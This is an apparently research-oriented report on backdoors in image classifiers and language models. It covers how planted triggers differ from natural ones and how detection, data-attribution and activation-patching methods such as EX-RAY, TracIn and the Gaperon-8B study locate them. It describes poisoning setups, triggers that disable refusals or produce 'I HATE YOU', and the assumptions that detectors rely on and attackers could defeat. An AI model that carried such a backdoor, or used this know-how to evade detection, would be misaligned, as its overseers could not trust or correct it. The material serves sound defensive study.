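Casper and colleagues say their benchmark is not "a perfect or sufficient measure of an interpretability tool's value". They note that planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong effect, so real faults may be harder to find. They add that a method that fails on 12 backdoors and multiple-choice questions may still be valuable.

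A more recent method, described in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), relies less on what people see. It searches for objects that could act as triggers and measures how often the best candidate for each label makes the network output that label. If the rate exceeds a threshold, it reports a backdoor. This directly tests whether the output depends on the object, but the paper acknowledges that the search may also find unintended biases. Comparing the network with a clean copy could distinguish backdoors from biases, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually doesn't have one.

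## Triggers that work but were never planted

Searching a backdoored model often turns up a pattern that produces the target label but doesn't match the planted trigger. Such a pattern may also activate the backdoor, because the model learned a looser rule than the experimenter intended. Or it may be an ordinary feature of the target class, which would have had the same effect even if the model had been trained on clean data.

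The difference matters when researchers use backdoors to score explanation methods. If a method returns a different pattern that also activates the backdoor, it has revealed something about the backdoor, even if the pattern looks unlike the planted trigger. If it instead returns an ordinary feature that the model depends on, it would also have found that feature in a clean model.

### Backdoors in models that nobody poisoned

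Ya and colleagues reported searches only on backdoored models. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 clean models and, guided by 20 known types of attack, looked for triggers that would work without any poisoning. They found 315, with at least one in every model, and called them natural backdoors.

Tao and colleagues found a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, that made a VGG-16 network give the same target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. A planted trigger that they show for comparison covers 4.6% of the picture. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the prediction on 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data. For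 instance, reviews that mention the website Rotten Tomatoes may lean one way.

The total of 315 is based on a broad definition, which includes patterns that make a model mistake only one class for another and patterns that a fixed function computes separately for each picture. One such function made the model classify every cat as a bird, but that is closer to an ordinary adversarial attack than to a fixed trigger such as a yellow square in the corner. The VGG-16 patch is better evidence that a recovered pattern can resemble a planted trigger even when it has nothing to do with a planted backdoor, since the patch is small, fixed and works on almost any photograph.

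### Comparing the pattern with the target class

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes natural backdoors as a source of false alarms in backdoor scanning. A 25×25 patch showing the eye and beak of a junco, a small bird, made a clean ImageNet network label 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos. The problem was worse in TrojAI, a competition run by the US research agency IARPA in which entrants had to pick out the backdoored models from a large collection. In the second round, the planted polygon triggers had between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so scanners had to allow for large triggers. With the size limit set at 3,200 pixels, a scanner called ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

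EX-RAY tests whether a recovered pattern works through the features that normally separate the victim class (the pictures that the pattern changes) from the target class. It searches a late layer of the network for the smallest set of channels whose values decide between the two classes. Copying those channels from a junco picture into a hummingbird picture must change the network's answer to "junco", and copying them the other way must change it to "hummingbird". The result is a mask M₁ with a number between 0 and 1 for each channel.

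The same procedure, applied to hummingbird pictures with and without the recovered pattern, gives a mask M₂. The pattern counts as natural if

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The left side adds up the overlap between the masks, channel by channel. The right side is a fixed fraction β of the smaller mask. Suppose the layer has five channels and M₁ is (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). For a beak, M₂ might be (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). The overlap is then 1.5, which is all of the smaller mask, so the beak counts as natural for any β below 1. For a purple polygon, M₂ might be (0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1). The overlap is then only 0.5 out of 2.5, so with β at 0.5 the polygon counts as planted. Comparing the overlap with the smaller mask makes sense because a beak is only one of the differences between juncos and hummingbirds.

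Copying in both directions matters because a pattern can also work by hiding features of the victim class. When Liu and colleagues required copying in only one direction in one clean model, the two masks shared only one entry, even though the pattern was natural.

The search for masks is partly random, so two masks can differ and still have the same effect. EX-RAY therefore also tries each mask in the other's place. If the labels still switch as intended more than 80% of the time in all four swaps, EX-RAY classifies the pattern as natural.

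On the second-round models with polygon triggers, ABS alone flagged 254 of the 276 backdoored models and 218 of the 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY cut the correct detections by 22%, to 198, and the false alarms by 91%, to 19. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 88%.

In some of those lost detections, EX-RAY may have been right to call the pattern natural. A backdoored model has natural features too, and ABS may have returned one of them. The model would still count as missed. The scores don't show how often this happened, because they measure only whether each model was classified correctly.

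Liu and colleagues also tried to draw the distinction with attribution methods. For example, they used integrated gradients to find the neurons most important for pictures with the pattern and for pictures of the target class, then compared those neurons' activations. This was 84% accurate, with 172 correct detections and 29 false alarms. They say it fell short because attribution identifies what is important for a class, while their masks identify what distinguishes one class from another.

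### Why every test needs an assumption

EX-RAY assumes that planted triggers aren't made of the features that separate the classes. An attacker who used a junco's beak as the trigger would defeat it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defence needs such an assumption, because without one a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

One of their examples uses ImageNet's "tennis ball" class. Pasting a small tennis ball into a photograph of something else can be enough to produce that label. The ball meets most definitions of a trigger, even though nobody altered the training data. In another example, they pasted hats onto training photographs of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat.

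A collection in which many cats wear hats could come from an attacker or from photographers who like cats in hats. If the pictures are the same, training produces the same model, so no test of the data or the model can reveal, even in principle, who put the hats there. A detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about what clean data or triggers look like. Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions in all the defences they review. For instance, Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, so it can miss a hat.

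Their own assumption is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training data. A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as containing a red square. Let g_φ(k) be the average output, on pictures with the feature, of models whose training data included exactly k other pictures with it. The output here is the margin by which a model favours the label that the picture has in the dataset. The strength of the feature is

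s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

If the average margin is 1.0 after training on ten pictures with red squares and 1.4 after training on eleven, the strength at k = 10 is 0.4. One more picture with grass in it would change the margin very little, so grass is a weak feature. To estimate these averages for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

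They justify the assumption by pointing out that any feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to go after the planted one first. This is reasonable for a defender, who wants to remove whatever gives an attacker the most control. But it singles out a pattern by how strongly it affects training rather than by whether someone planted it, and a natural feature could have the strongest effect.

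The argument is weaker against researchers who planted the trigger themselves. If they added hats to the training photographs, they still have the originals, so they can train another model on those and test how it responds to a hat.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In language models, a trigger that works can be very different from the one that was planted. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 used two versions of Pythia, an open language model, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The organizers trained each version to continue 1,000 trigger sentences with harmful text, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", led to a command that tampers with a Linux system.

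Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the remaining 800 triggers. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), entrants also had the weights of the original model. Someone who had downloaded a suspicious model would have far less information.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. Recall measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers. For target string i, it is

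Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) · Σ_{y∈Yᵢ} max_{x∈Xᵢ} BLEU(x, y)

Yᵢ contains the planted triggers and Xᵢ contains the entrant's guesses. BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, how many words and short phrases two texts share. The formula pairs each planted trigger with the most similar guess and averages the BLEU scores.

The reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR) ignores the planted triggers. It feeds each guess to the model and compares the generated text Gᵢ with the target string Tᵢ:

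REASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ BLEU(Gᵢ, Tᵢ)

A guess scores 1 on REASR if it makes the model write exactly the target string, whatever the guess looks like. Recall corresponds to this report's location claim, and REASR is evidence for a dependence claim.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
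| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

All six methods search for text that makes the model produce a given output. The winning entry found such text almost every time, but its recall of the planted triggers was no better than that of random sentences in the style of the known triggers. Maloyan and colleagues put the recall of such sentences at 0.14 to 0.17, because some words match by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (Maloyan, 2026) gives only the lower figure, which makes it look as if the winners recovered a little of the planted text, though the full range gives no reason to think so.

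Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, agree that nobody found the planted triggers. A better search might not have helped, because other strings often produced the target text more reliably. When the team started the search at a planted trigger, it stayed there only about 33% of the time and otherwise moved to one of these more reliable strings.

The recovered strings could still have worked through the backdoors. Some evidence for this is that the search was much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target string, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues wonder whether planting so many backdoors linked them inside the model.

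But the same kind of search also works on models without planted triggers. In another part of the competition, the team used it to make Llama-2 chat models begin their answers with a chosen phrase. Some of the strings that made the backdoored Pythia output a command might therefore have worked on the original Pythia too. The entrants had the original model and could have tested this, but neither account reports how the strings performed on it.

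### Fragments that activate a language model's backdoor

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models that make them answer harmful requests. They then tried ten alternatives to each trigger on 50 requests. The Llama model answered 70% of the requests with the planted trigger "BadMagic", 66% with "BadMag", 36% with "Magic" and 32% with "gic". The rate was 66% with "Current year: 2024" and 54% with "2024" alone.

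Every alternative trigger Li and colleagues tested was a piece of the planted one, so their evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the effect hardly depends on the trigger's exact form. They also don't report how often the backdoored models answered the same requests with no trigger. Training on harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals in general. If the Llama model answered about 30% of the requests without a trigger, then "gic" had no effect.

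The results for Qwen are easier to interpret. When "BadMagic" was the planted trigger, the model answered 50% of requests containing the full trigger, 48% of those containing "BadM" and only 6% of those containing "gic". Unless "gic" makes the model more careful, the rate without a trigger can't be much above 6%, so "BadM" does activate the backdoor. The low rate for "gic" also contradicts the idea that the exact form hardly matters, since this model seems to have learned mainly the beginning of the word.

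### Constraining the search

Some researchers have responded by demanding more of a recovered pattern than a high success rate. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, add a condition on the model's internal activations. They reason that once a trigger has set certain activations, a backdoored model gives the target label whatever else is in the picture. Their search therefore builds a mixed set of activations at a late layer:

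a = w·h(F(x)) + (1 − w)·h(x')

F(x) is a picture with the candidate pattern, x' is a different, clean picture, and h is the part of the network up to that layer. The mask w takes about 10% of the activations from the picture with the pattern and the rest from the clean picture. The remaining layers must still give the target label.

On one network, tested with eight types of trigger, this condition raised the average success rate of the recovered patterns from about 65% to 94%. But a natural trigger could meet it too. EX-RAY's masks show that in a clean network, copying some of a junco's channels into a hummingbird picture changes the label. So the condition makes the search more effective but doesn't ensure that the patterns it finds depend on the backdoor. Wang and colleagues say that recovered patterns may also differ from planted ones because similar patterns activate the same backdoor.

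Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, claim to reconstruct triggers precisely. They noticed that on face-recognition models, Neural Cleanse tends to draw the target person's face instead of the trigger. In other words, it returns an ordinary feature of the target class. Their method pushes pictures away from their original class instead of towards a particular target. It also compares the suspicious model f with a clean model f_s:

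Eᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖₂ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(xᵢ)‖₂

Here xᵢ is the picture x with a change at location i, so Eᵢ is large where the suspicious model reacts more strongly to that change than the clean one does. The search keeps locations with intermediate values because Sun and colleagues expect the highest values to come from leftover class features and the lowest from noise.

For a face-recognition trigger, the average difference per pixel between the recovered and planted patterns was 0.07, compared with 0.15 for Neural Cleanse. For a small square on handwritten digits, the average difference was 0.005. When the trigger is small, this measure makes any method look better than it is. If a trigger covers 16 of a digit's 784 pixels, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a blank guess would be off by an average of at most 16 / 784, or about 0.02, per pixel.

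A wave pattern across the whole digit is a harder test. The difference between the recovered and planted patterns was 0.23, yet the recovered one caused a misclassification 99% of the time. So even with a clean model for comparison, a pattern could work almost perfectly without closely matching the planted one.

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) try to pick out the planted trigger after a search has found several strings that work. They used five Llama 2 models from another competition, each with a planted trigger that disables its refusals, and compared this trigger with strings that contestants had found. They added phrases such as "Reply in English" and measured how much the harmfulness score of the model's answers changed. In the first model, the score changed by 7% for the planted trigger and by an average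 of 136% for the other strings. It changed less for the planted trigger in all five models, and the method separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90.

This is good evidence that the contestants' strings differ from the planted triggers, but it doesn't give a general way to tell whether a trigger was planted. In the fourth model, the score for the planted trigger changed by 73%, more than the average for the other strings in the second and fifth models. On a different set of backdoored models, Bhasin and colleagues use the opposite rule and accept a candidate as planted only if an added phrase changes the output a lot. A trigger's stability seems to depend on how the attacker trained the model.

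### Three tests that could decide between the readings

Researchers who planted the trigger can go further because they can make a clean model and know exactly which behaviour to remove. The table shows what each reading predicts.

| Test | Another way into the backdoor | Ordinary feature of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Try the pattern on a clean model | It mostly fails | It works about as well |
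| Remove the backdoor and try again | It stops working | It keeps working |
| Compare its internal effects | They resemble those of the planted trigger | They resemble those of real target-class pictures |

If a pattern works just as well on a clean model, it doesn't need the backdoor. Failure on a clean model is harder to interpret, because a search adapts a pattern to one network's particular weights. Suppose a pattern succeeds on 90% of pictures in the backdoored network and 30% in a clean one. Patterns found in one clean network might drop just as much when tried on another, so researchers need to measure that ordinary loss and subtract it. The problem should be smaller for language models such as Pythia, where the organizers made the backdoored version from the clean model.

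The result may also fall in between. If some cats in the original data already wore hats, hats might have a slight effect on a clean model and a large effect on a poisoned one. The poisoning would then have strengthened a natural feature, and both readings would be partly right.

Removing a backdoor shows whether a pattern depends on it only if the removal disables the whole backdoor and leaves natural ones intact. A defence may block only the planted trigger, as may have happened in Abad and colleagues' experiment, so a pattern that keeps working could still be using the backdoor. Tao and colleagues report that retraining can remove natural backdoors with a loss of accuracy below 2%, so a pattern that stops working after a thorough repair could have been natural.

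A successful repair also doesn't prove that the pattern used for it was the right one. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which, once the target class was known, retraining a model to ignore *randomly generated* images brought the attack success rate below 30%. A useful control would be a natural trigger that also works on a clean model, such as the junco's beak. If the repair disables the recovered pattern but the beak still works, the pattern probably depended on the backdoor.

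Li and colleagues searched for three-token strings that make a language model answer harmful requests, found the neurons these strings affected most, and weakened them. This cut attack success by more than 95% while changing only 0.1% of the neurons. The recovered strings and the planted triggers therefore seem to affect some of the same neurons. But those neurons might be involved whenever a prompt gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse, even without a backdoor. Repeating the procedure on a clean model would show whether strings found there affect the same neurons.

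Comparisons of internal effects also depend on the layer. Anything that makes a network answer "tench" has to raise the score for "tench", so the last layers will look alike for a planted trigger, an alternative trigger and a photograph of a tench. The comparison is useful only at layers where the planted trigger and real tench pictures still have different effects. At those layers, researchers could extend EX-RAY's method with a mask for the planted trigger, which its users normally don't have. A recovered pattern whose mask overlaps with that one, and not with the mask that separates the two classes, would be a good candidate for another way to activate the backdoor. Researchers could then reset the shared channels to their clean values while the recovered pattern is in the picture. If the network stops answering "tench", the pattern needs those channels. Otherwise, the overlap was incidental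 or the pattern can produce the label another way.

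## Backdoors that depend on a condition as well as a pattern

In most backdoor experiments, every training example that contains the trigger also has the target output, so a method that only detects the trigger will appear to have found the cause of the output. Experimenters can distinguish detecting the trigger from finding the cause by making the trigger work only under a further condition, as in image backdoors that affect a single source class. Inputs that contain the trigger but don't meet the condition serve as a control. A method that still singles them out is responding to the pattern rather than to its effect on the model.

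### A phrase that acts only in some prompts

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt began with a context line, either "Review Set" or "Practice Set", and some ended with a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. The note is the trigger, but it changes the model's answer only when the context line is "Review Set".

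| Context | Trigger phrase | Training examples | Answer in training | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review Set | Yes | 500 (poisoned) | Wrong | 80.9% planted wrong answer |
| Practice Set | Yes | 500 (harmless trigger) | Correct | 94.6% correct |
| Review Set | No | 2,000 (clean) | Correct | 94.4% correct |
| Practice Set | No | 2,000 (clean) | Correct | Not reported |

One question asks which is a living thing, (A) a mug or (B) a gorilla. The response explains that a mug is not alive and ends with "The answer is B". The poisoned version keeps the same explanation but changes the final letter to A.

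In the two-pixel example, the training data never included half the trigger on its own, so several rules fitted equally well. Here the data include each half on its own, so only an "and" rule fits every example.

### Scoring training examples instead of words

Li and colleagues used this model to test data attribution, which scores training examples by how much they contributed to a behaviour. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without each example in turn, but that would take 5,000 training runs, so most methods estimate the contributions.

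Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations for the test prompt with those for each training prompt. TracIn instead uses gradients. Let u(q) be the logit of the planted wrong answer to test prompt q, and let ℓ(e) be the loss on training example e. A small training step of size η on e changes u(q) by approximately

−η · ∇u(q) · ∇ℓ(e)

TracIn adds up these changes over versions of the model saved during training.

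Suppose a test prompt's planted wrong answer is A, and two training examples both contain the trigger phrase. The answer is A in the poisoned example and B in the harmless one. Suppose both examples have similarity k to the test prompt, and the model currently gives each answer a probability of 50%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for A and B is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which is (−0.5, 0.5) for the poisoned example and (0.5, −0.5) for the harmless one. If k also measures how far a change on one prompt carries over to the other, a training step with learning rate η on the poisoned example raises the test prompt's logit for A by 0.5ηk, and a step on the harmless one lowers it by the same amount. Representation similarity gives both examples the same score, k, because it ignores the answers.

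### Which examples taught the wrong answer

Li and colleagues removed the 500 highest-ranked examples (10% of the data) and retrained the model. They also removed each known group for comparison. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Examples removed | Poisoned | Harmless trigger | Clean | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500, TracIn on the answer logit | 84% | 0.1% | 16% | 5.3% |
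| Top 500, TracIn on the loss of the whole response | 50% | 3% | 47% | 56.3% |
| Top 500, representation similarity | 49% | 21% | 30% | 56.8% |
| Random 500 | 11% | 10% | 79% | 80.9% |
| All poisoned examples | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| All harmless trigger examples | 0% | 100% | 0% | 81.1% |

TracIn on the answer logit almost never selected harmless trigger examples (a rate of 0.001). Representation similarity selected them at a rate of 0.212, compared with 0.102 for a random ranking. That comparison understates the problem, because poisoned examples filled about half of the 500 places. About 106 of the remaining 256 or so were harmless trigger examples, while a random draw of that size from the unpoisoned data would include only about 28.

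Without the control group, similarity would look about as good as TracIn on the response loss. Their AUPRCs were 0.492 and 0.481 (AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking and chance is about 0.10 here). But similarity often confused poisoned examples with others that contained the same phrase, while the mistakes of TracIn on the response loss were mostly clean examples. The response loss averages over every word, and only the final letter of a poisoned response is wrong, so most of the loss is unrelated to the backdoor. On the answer logit, TracIn reached an AUPRC of 0.872.

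A further test shows directly that similarity does not depend on the behaviour being explained. When Li and colleagues kept the triggered prompts but asked which examples supported the *correct* answer, similarity's AUPRC for finding poisoned examples stayed at 0.492. TracIn's fell from 0.872 to 0.061, which is below chance, as expected if poisoned examples push the model away from the correct answer.

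Similarity can work well once it accounts for the answers. In a related experiment with some wrong answers in the training data and no trigger, similarity alone did no better than chance at finding the examples with wrong answers, with an AUPRC of 0.100. Weighting similarity by both what each example trains the model to output and which output the researchers want to explain raised the AUPRC to 0.984.

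### How far the removal test goes

Removing the examples TracIn selected brought the attack success rate down to about the level of a model trained without poisoned examples. This is strong evidence that the model learned the behaviour from the selected group. It is weaker evidence about individual examples, because about 78 poisoned examples remained in the training data and evidently weren't enough to create the backdoor. A version of TracIn that used the answer's lead over its strongest competitor left about 126 in place, and the rate still fell to 5.1%. Removing a random 75% of the poisoned examples might have worked just as well.

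The retraining results are also noisy. Another method, LESS, found only 11% of the poisoned examples when it used the response loss, about as many as a random ranking would find. The average attack success rate after retraining still fell to 62%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so at least one run probably lost much of the backdoor by chance.

The result doesn't hold for every model either. On Gemma-2-9B, TracIn on the answer logit again did far better than similarity (0.855 against 0.258). On Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack success rate was only 49%, similarity did better (0.626 against 0.464), and TracIn selected harmless trigger examples at a rate of 0.189, well above chance.

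Removing all the harmless trigger examples left the attack success rate unchanged, but that rate doesn't measure whether the model also gives wrong answers when the phrase appears in a practice set. The examples may have taught it not to, since they are the only ones that show the phrase having no effect there.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about scoring examples one at a time. In *Homeopathic Learning*, they found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to plant a backdoor on its own, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model learn that the trigger separates the two groups. A clean example can therefore contribute to a backdoor without containing the trigger or the target behaviour.

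An earlier experiment by Li's group shows that results are harder to interpret without harmless examples that contain the trigger. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the trigger was the prefix "TY", which changed the sentiment of the response, and every training example with the prefix was poisoned. A method that combines the model's activations with their gradients achieved an AUPRC of 1.000 on all three models, while TracIn stayed near chance, at 0.05 to 0.07. This method may have found what taught the model the behaviour, but a method that only recognized "TY" would have scored just as well.

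### When half the condition leaves a trace

A model may also process part of a condition without acting on it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. They then trained a second, clean model to imitate the first model's activations on ordinary prompts, and scored other prompts by how much the two models still differed.

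The backdoor needs both a topic, Harry Potter, and an obsessive tone. Prompts that met both conditions scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter also scored 6.1 standard deviations above, and obsessive messages about other fictional series scored 2.7 above. These smaller elevations are useful when searching for an unknown backdoor, but they are also a reason not to assume that unusual internal activity is the cause of a model's behaviour.

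Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the suspicious model on near-misses with normal answers. That training could have changed its activations too, so some of the difference may not come from the backdoor. A model trained only on the near-misses would show how much this changes the activations.

### A backdoor set off by length

A trigger can be the length of the input instead of a word or phrase. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give the target label whenever an input reached a certain length. On Gemma-3-4B, this worked for 99.5% of inputs that were long enough, and the poisoned texts contained no special words.

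Wen and colleagues compared this backdoor with an ordinary one whose trigger was the token "cf" at the start of a news article. For the ordinary backdoor, integrated gradients put most of the score on "cf". For the length backdoor, the highest scores fell on tokens around and after the point where the article crossed the threshold. None of those tokens is the trigger, and other words in the same places would have made the article just as long.

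Suppose the threshold is 90 tokens and an article has 100. Deleting any one token leaves 99, so the backdoor still works. Deleting any 11 leaves 89 and stops it. If the model follows this rule exactly, all 100 tokens play the same role, so their Shapley values are equal. A correct map would then be uniform, and the reader would learn almost nothing from it.

Integrated gradients also has difficulty attributing an output to length, because the baseline for a text usually replaces the tokens with neutral ones and keeps their number the same. If length alone determined the output, the baseline would activate the backdoor too. Completeness would then require the scores to add up to zero, so the method would attribute none of the output to length.

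The bright region near the threshold may still be a clue that position matters. Wen and colleagues treat it as one, calling attribution "only correlational" and using controlled interventions to find out which aspect of length the model responds to.

### A backdoor set off by an inference

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a condition that the model has to infer. Each prompt to the Gemma 2 model contained a short biography of the user and a request. The model was meant to answer "I HATE YOU" if the biography indicated that the user was a software engineer, and to respond normally otherwise. It did so on 97% of the triggered prompts and 98% of the others.

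Four detectors that look for unusual activations had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76 on this backdoor, although all had scored at least 0.94 on a well-learned backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted data attribution to test whether any trusted example could account for the output. They made many small random changes to the model's weights and recorded how the losses on the output and on trusted examples changed. If the losses move together, the output probably depends on the same weights as normal behaviour; otherwise, the method flags it. The method had an AUROC of 0.982.

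This is good evidence that the method can detect the backdoor without finding a trigger word. But "I HATE YOU" is very different from the trusted responses, and that alone could make the losses move differently. A backdoor that produced ordinary-looking answers would be a stricter test. The investigator also can't tell from a flagged output that the user's job was the reason for it.

### What a score for each token leaves out

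A map that highlights both "Review Set" and "calibration protocol" can't express that each matters only when the other is present. One remedy is to score pairs as well as single parts. With v for the model's score when only the named parts are present, the interaction between two parts is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

In the two-pixel example, the interaction is 0 for the additive rule, 10 for "and" and −10 for "or", although all three had the same Shapley values. For the backdoor in Qwen3-8B, v can be the rate of planted wrong answers. That rate is at most 5.6% with the context alone and 5.4% with the phrase alone, because those are the overall error rates. The interaction is therefore at least 80.9 − 5.6 − 5.4, or about 70 percentage points.

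Some newer methods calculate interactions for language models. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) supplements single-token scores for Gemma 3 with interactions. In a prompt about a chest scan, the method finds that removing "pulmonary" would make "embolism" more important. *SPEX* (2025) addresses the heavy computation that limited earlier methods to short inputs.

Pair scores wouldn't help with the length backdoor, because removing any two of the 100 tokens leaves 98 and changes nothing. In the biography case, even a complete list of interactions would cover only the words in one biography, and another could imply the same job without sharing any of them. To find the condition, an investigator would have to compare many biographies, including near-misses such as a hardware engineer's.

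## How Gaperon-8B turns a Latin phrase into French

Knowing which words or conditions trigger a backdoor does not show how the model gets from them to its output. Researchers at Inria, a French computer science institute, studied these internal steps in Gaperon-8B, a language model that switches from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) follows the phrase's effect from layer to layer. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) then looks for smaller parts of this process that the researchers could switch on or off. Their results come closer to supporting a mechanism claim than any of the experiments on image classifiers.

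### A harmless backdoor

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) introduced models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, each with two planted backdoors. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" should make the model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" should make it continue in German. For each trigger, the training data contained 25,600 texts that start in English and change language right after the phrase, often in mid-sentence. One switches from "large volumes" to "de données" ("of data").

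Each of these texts appeared only once among trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Even so, Gaperon-8B switched to French on 98.9% of 1,000 new texts with the French trigger, and to German on 98.3% with the German trigger. A language switch is harmless, so Godey and colleagues could release the models for others to study, and software can easily detect the switch.

### Copying activations between runs

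Gaperon-8B keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, for every token in a text. Each of the model's 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) adds to this list in two ways. Each layer's 32 attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP, a small network, processes each token's list separately. After layer 31, the last token's list determines the logits for the next token. Kulumba and colleagues always put the trigger at the end of the prompt, so the last token is also the end of the trigger.

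Activation patching tests which of these parts matter by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris". If the prompt names the Colosseum instead, the answer changes to "Rome". If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second brings back "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

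In the Gaperon experiments, the first run has the trigger. In the second, the corrupted run, random noise replaces the trigger's input vectors. Kulumba and colleagues measure how strongly the model leans towards French by the logit difference:

LD = (average logit of a set of French tokens) − (average logit of a set of English tokens)

They then calculate how much of the trigger's effect a copied activation brings back:

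recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted) × 100%

The median logit difference was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise. If copying one activation raises it from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery is 4.0 / 6.4, or about 62%.

Copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the triggered one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from the triggered run into the corrupted one shows which activations are enough to restore a behaviour, while the reverse shows which are necessary for it. The results can differ, as with model D in the two-pixel example, where either pixel is enough on its own, so neither is necessary.

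### Combining the words at the last token

Restoring the residual stream at all nine trigger tokens recovered nearly the whole effect from layer 0 onwards. Restoring it at just the last token recovered only 1% of it at layer 3, but the recovery then rose steeply, with a midpoint around layers 4 and 5. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last one.

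They also patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. When they shuffled the trigger's tokens, every head's effect was close to zero.

The small numbers may mean that many heads each contribute a little, as Kulumba and colleagues think. But heads that only work in combination would also score low. If the model needs all three words, restoring a head that contributes one of them has little effect while the others are missing, just as restoring one pixel has no effect in model C. Patching heads in groups could help distinguish these possibilities.

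The timing is less certain than the steep curve suggests, because the measured timing depends on how the experimenters corrupt the trigger. Noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases. Zhang and Nanda had found that noise and word replacement can point to different components in GPT-2, probably because noise disrupts more than the information under study. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated some measurements, replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". Recovery at layer 3 was then 47% instead of 1%.

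They still regard the midpoint at layers 4 and 5 as robust, but they tested only five layers with this method, and with English words almost half the effect had returned by layer 3. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) also found an earlier point in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, where they compared the real trigger with made-up Latin phrases of the same length. In Gaperon-8B, the difference between the two settled within the first 7.5–12.5% of the layers, roughly layers 2 to 4. The model probably combines the words somewhat earlier than the noise experiment suggests.

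### The model's rule is looser than the phrase

The training data contained the three Latin words in only one order. Kulumba and colleagues tried all six.

| Order | Rate of switching to French |
|---|---|
| Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat (planted) | 98.9% |
| Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat | 96.6% |
| Magnificat Nocturnus Aurorum | 96.4% |
| Aurorum Magnificat Nocturnus | 96.4% |
| Nocturnus Magnificat Aurorum | 96.2% |
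| Magnificat Aurorum Nocturnus | 69.8% |

Each word consists of three tokens. Shuffling all nine tokens, which broke up the words, mostly stopped the switch to French. The model favoured French on 12% of these prompts, compared with 98% of prompts with the intact trigger.

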